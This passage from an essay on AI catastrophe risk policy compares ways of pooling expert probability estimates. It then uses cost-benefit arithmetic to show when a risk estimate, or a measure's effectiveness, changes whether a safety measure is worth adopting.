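| The rest is ignorance | 0.32 / 1 | 0.32 / 1 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | 0.078 / 0.58 | 0.076 / 0.59 |

The same two answers, 15% and 20%, can produce a combined Belief of anywhere from 3% to 32%. The low results come from treating each expert's answer as independent evidence. If ten experts each said 20% and reported no ignorance, Dempster's rule would put the combined risk at about one in a million. That would make sense if each had separately discovered strong evidence against a catastrophe, but it is absurd if they have all read the same arguments, which is much closer to the situation with AI. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like averaging and would keep the combined risk at 20%.

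Lohn concedes that having several methods with such varied results is an important shortcoming, and that some of the results are paradoxical. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example of such a paradox. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and assigns 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and assigns 1% to a tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

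Lohn also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on something unknowable, and that experts might estimate them less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice. Lohn wants officials who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are more useful than the formulas for communicating the risk, which is the purpose. Experts can answer both in words, and their answers would give sceptics something to examine.

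### When does the number change the decision?

An official can often avoid arguing about the exact probability by asking how high it would have to be for a particular measure to be worthwhile. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the measure, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of the measure, and r the fraction by which it cuts the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the total expected cost is C + p(1 − r)L. The measure pays for itself if the second figure is smaller, which is the case when

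p > C/(rL)

If a measure costs 0.5% of L and cuts the risk by 25%, the threshold is 0.5% ÷ 25%, or 2%. That falls between the 2022 tournament's median forecasts for extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The table compares this measure with a cheaper one and a more expensive one.

| Cost as a share of L | Cut in risk | Threshold | Pays at 0.38%? | Pays at 3%? | Pays at 50%? |
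|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5% | 25% | 2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | No | No | Yes |

Superforecasters and AI experts could support the first measure and reject the third without settling which of them is right, but they would have to settle that to decide on the second. Someone who gave their median estimates equal weight would get 1.69% and reject the second measure. If that person also gave a 5% weight to Irving's 50%, the estimate would rise to about 4.1% and they would accept it, so a small change in the weight given to one estimate would reverse the decision.

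Small errors in the probability matter less than this suggests. Wrongly rejecting the second measure forgoes a net gain of only 0.025% of L if the true risk is 2.1%, which is little compared with the measure's cost, but 4.5% of L if the true risk is 20%. The large losses come from being wrong by a factor of ten, and estimates of AI risk differ by at least that much.

Some people would rather give a range, such as 0.38% to 3%, than a single number. That range is enough to show that the first measure is worthwhile and the third isn't, but deciding on the second requires a further rule. A cautious official might act if the top of the range is above the threshold, as Price's argument suggests, while one who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the burden of evidence might act only if the bottom is. Belief and Plausibility have the same problem when ignorance is large, because a Belief of 0.1%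 and a Plausibility of 99.7% leave almost every measure undecided. Lohn also warns that combining conflicting expert judgments can make it wrong to treat Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a range of probabilities.

### The size of the loss and the effect of the measure

Narayanan and Kapoor object that if L includes every person who might ever live, it becomes so large that the threshold falls almost to zero and this kind of calculation justifies nearly any measure. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. But those probabilities are in dispute, so the reply will persuade only people who already give them some credit.

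The problem remains even if we leave out future generations. If L is the death of 8 billion people, 0.5% of L is as bad as 40 million deaths, and hardly any policy would do that much harm. If a measure costs $1 trillion and a government values each life at $1 million, the cost is 0.0125% of L. If the measure cuts the risk by a quarter, the threshold is 0.05%, so even the superforecasters' median would justify it. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say that accepting a 1% risk leads to drastic policies, and want to know what the 1% is based on.

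However, the assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a quarter deserves as much suspicion as the 1%. If spending the same trillion dollars cut the risk by only 1%, the threshold would be 1.25%, and if it cut the risk by 0.1%, the threshold would be 12.5%. A measure might also raise the risk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the second measure in the table lowers the risk by a quarter and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by a quarter. On average it lowers the risk by 5%, and its threshold rises from 2% to 10%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions on AI development would increase the risk, no value of p could justify them on these grounds. Forecasters have published many estimates of p but very few of r, although a decision depends equally on both.

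This is less of an obstacle for measures that require little sacrifice. Advising the new institute for mathematicians takes little more than some of Gowers's time. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, but a treaty would also require far greater sacrifices. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Irving wants governments to build defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Any country can do this by itself, and the defences would be useful even if no AI system ever sought power. People who disagree about p can agree on measures like these, but they may not be enough. If the risk were 50%, a measure that cut it by a tenth would leave it at 45%.

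For more expensive measures, governments could decide how much risk to accept before anyone estimates it. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) outline a system in which developers model how their AI could cause harm, independent experts check the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits. Citizens could debate the limits openly, which would partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons. The estimates would still be weak. Touzet and colleagues note that industries such as nuclear power and aviation also require guarantees that certain failures cannot happen, and that AI developers can't yet give strong guarantees of this kind because they understand too little about how their systems work.

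The same arithmetic can show when it is better to wait for more evidence. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, and the measure again costs 0.5% of L and cuts the risk by a quarter. Adopting it now brings an average gain of about 2.01% of L. If a year of research would reveal the true risk, a government could wait and adopt the measure only if the risk turned out to be 20%, for an average gain of 2.25% of L. But the measure might work less well after a year's delay. Even if research were certain to reveal the true risk, waiting would be better only if the measure still cut the risk by more than about 22.6%, which means losing less than about a tenth of its effect. If Irving is right that research won't settle the question in time, waiting would weaken the measure without revealing the true risk.
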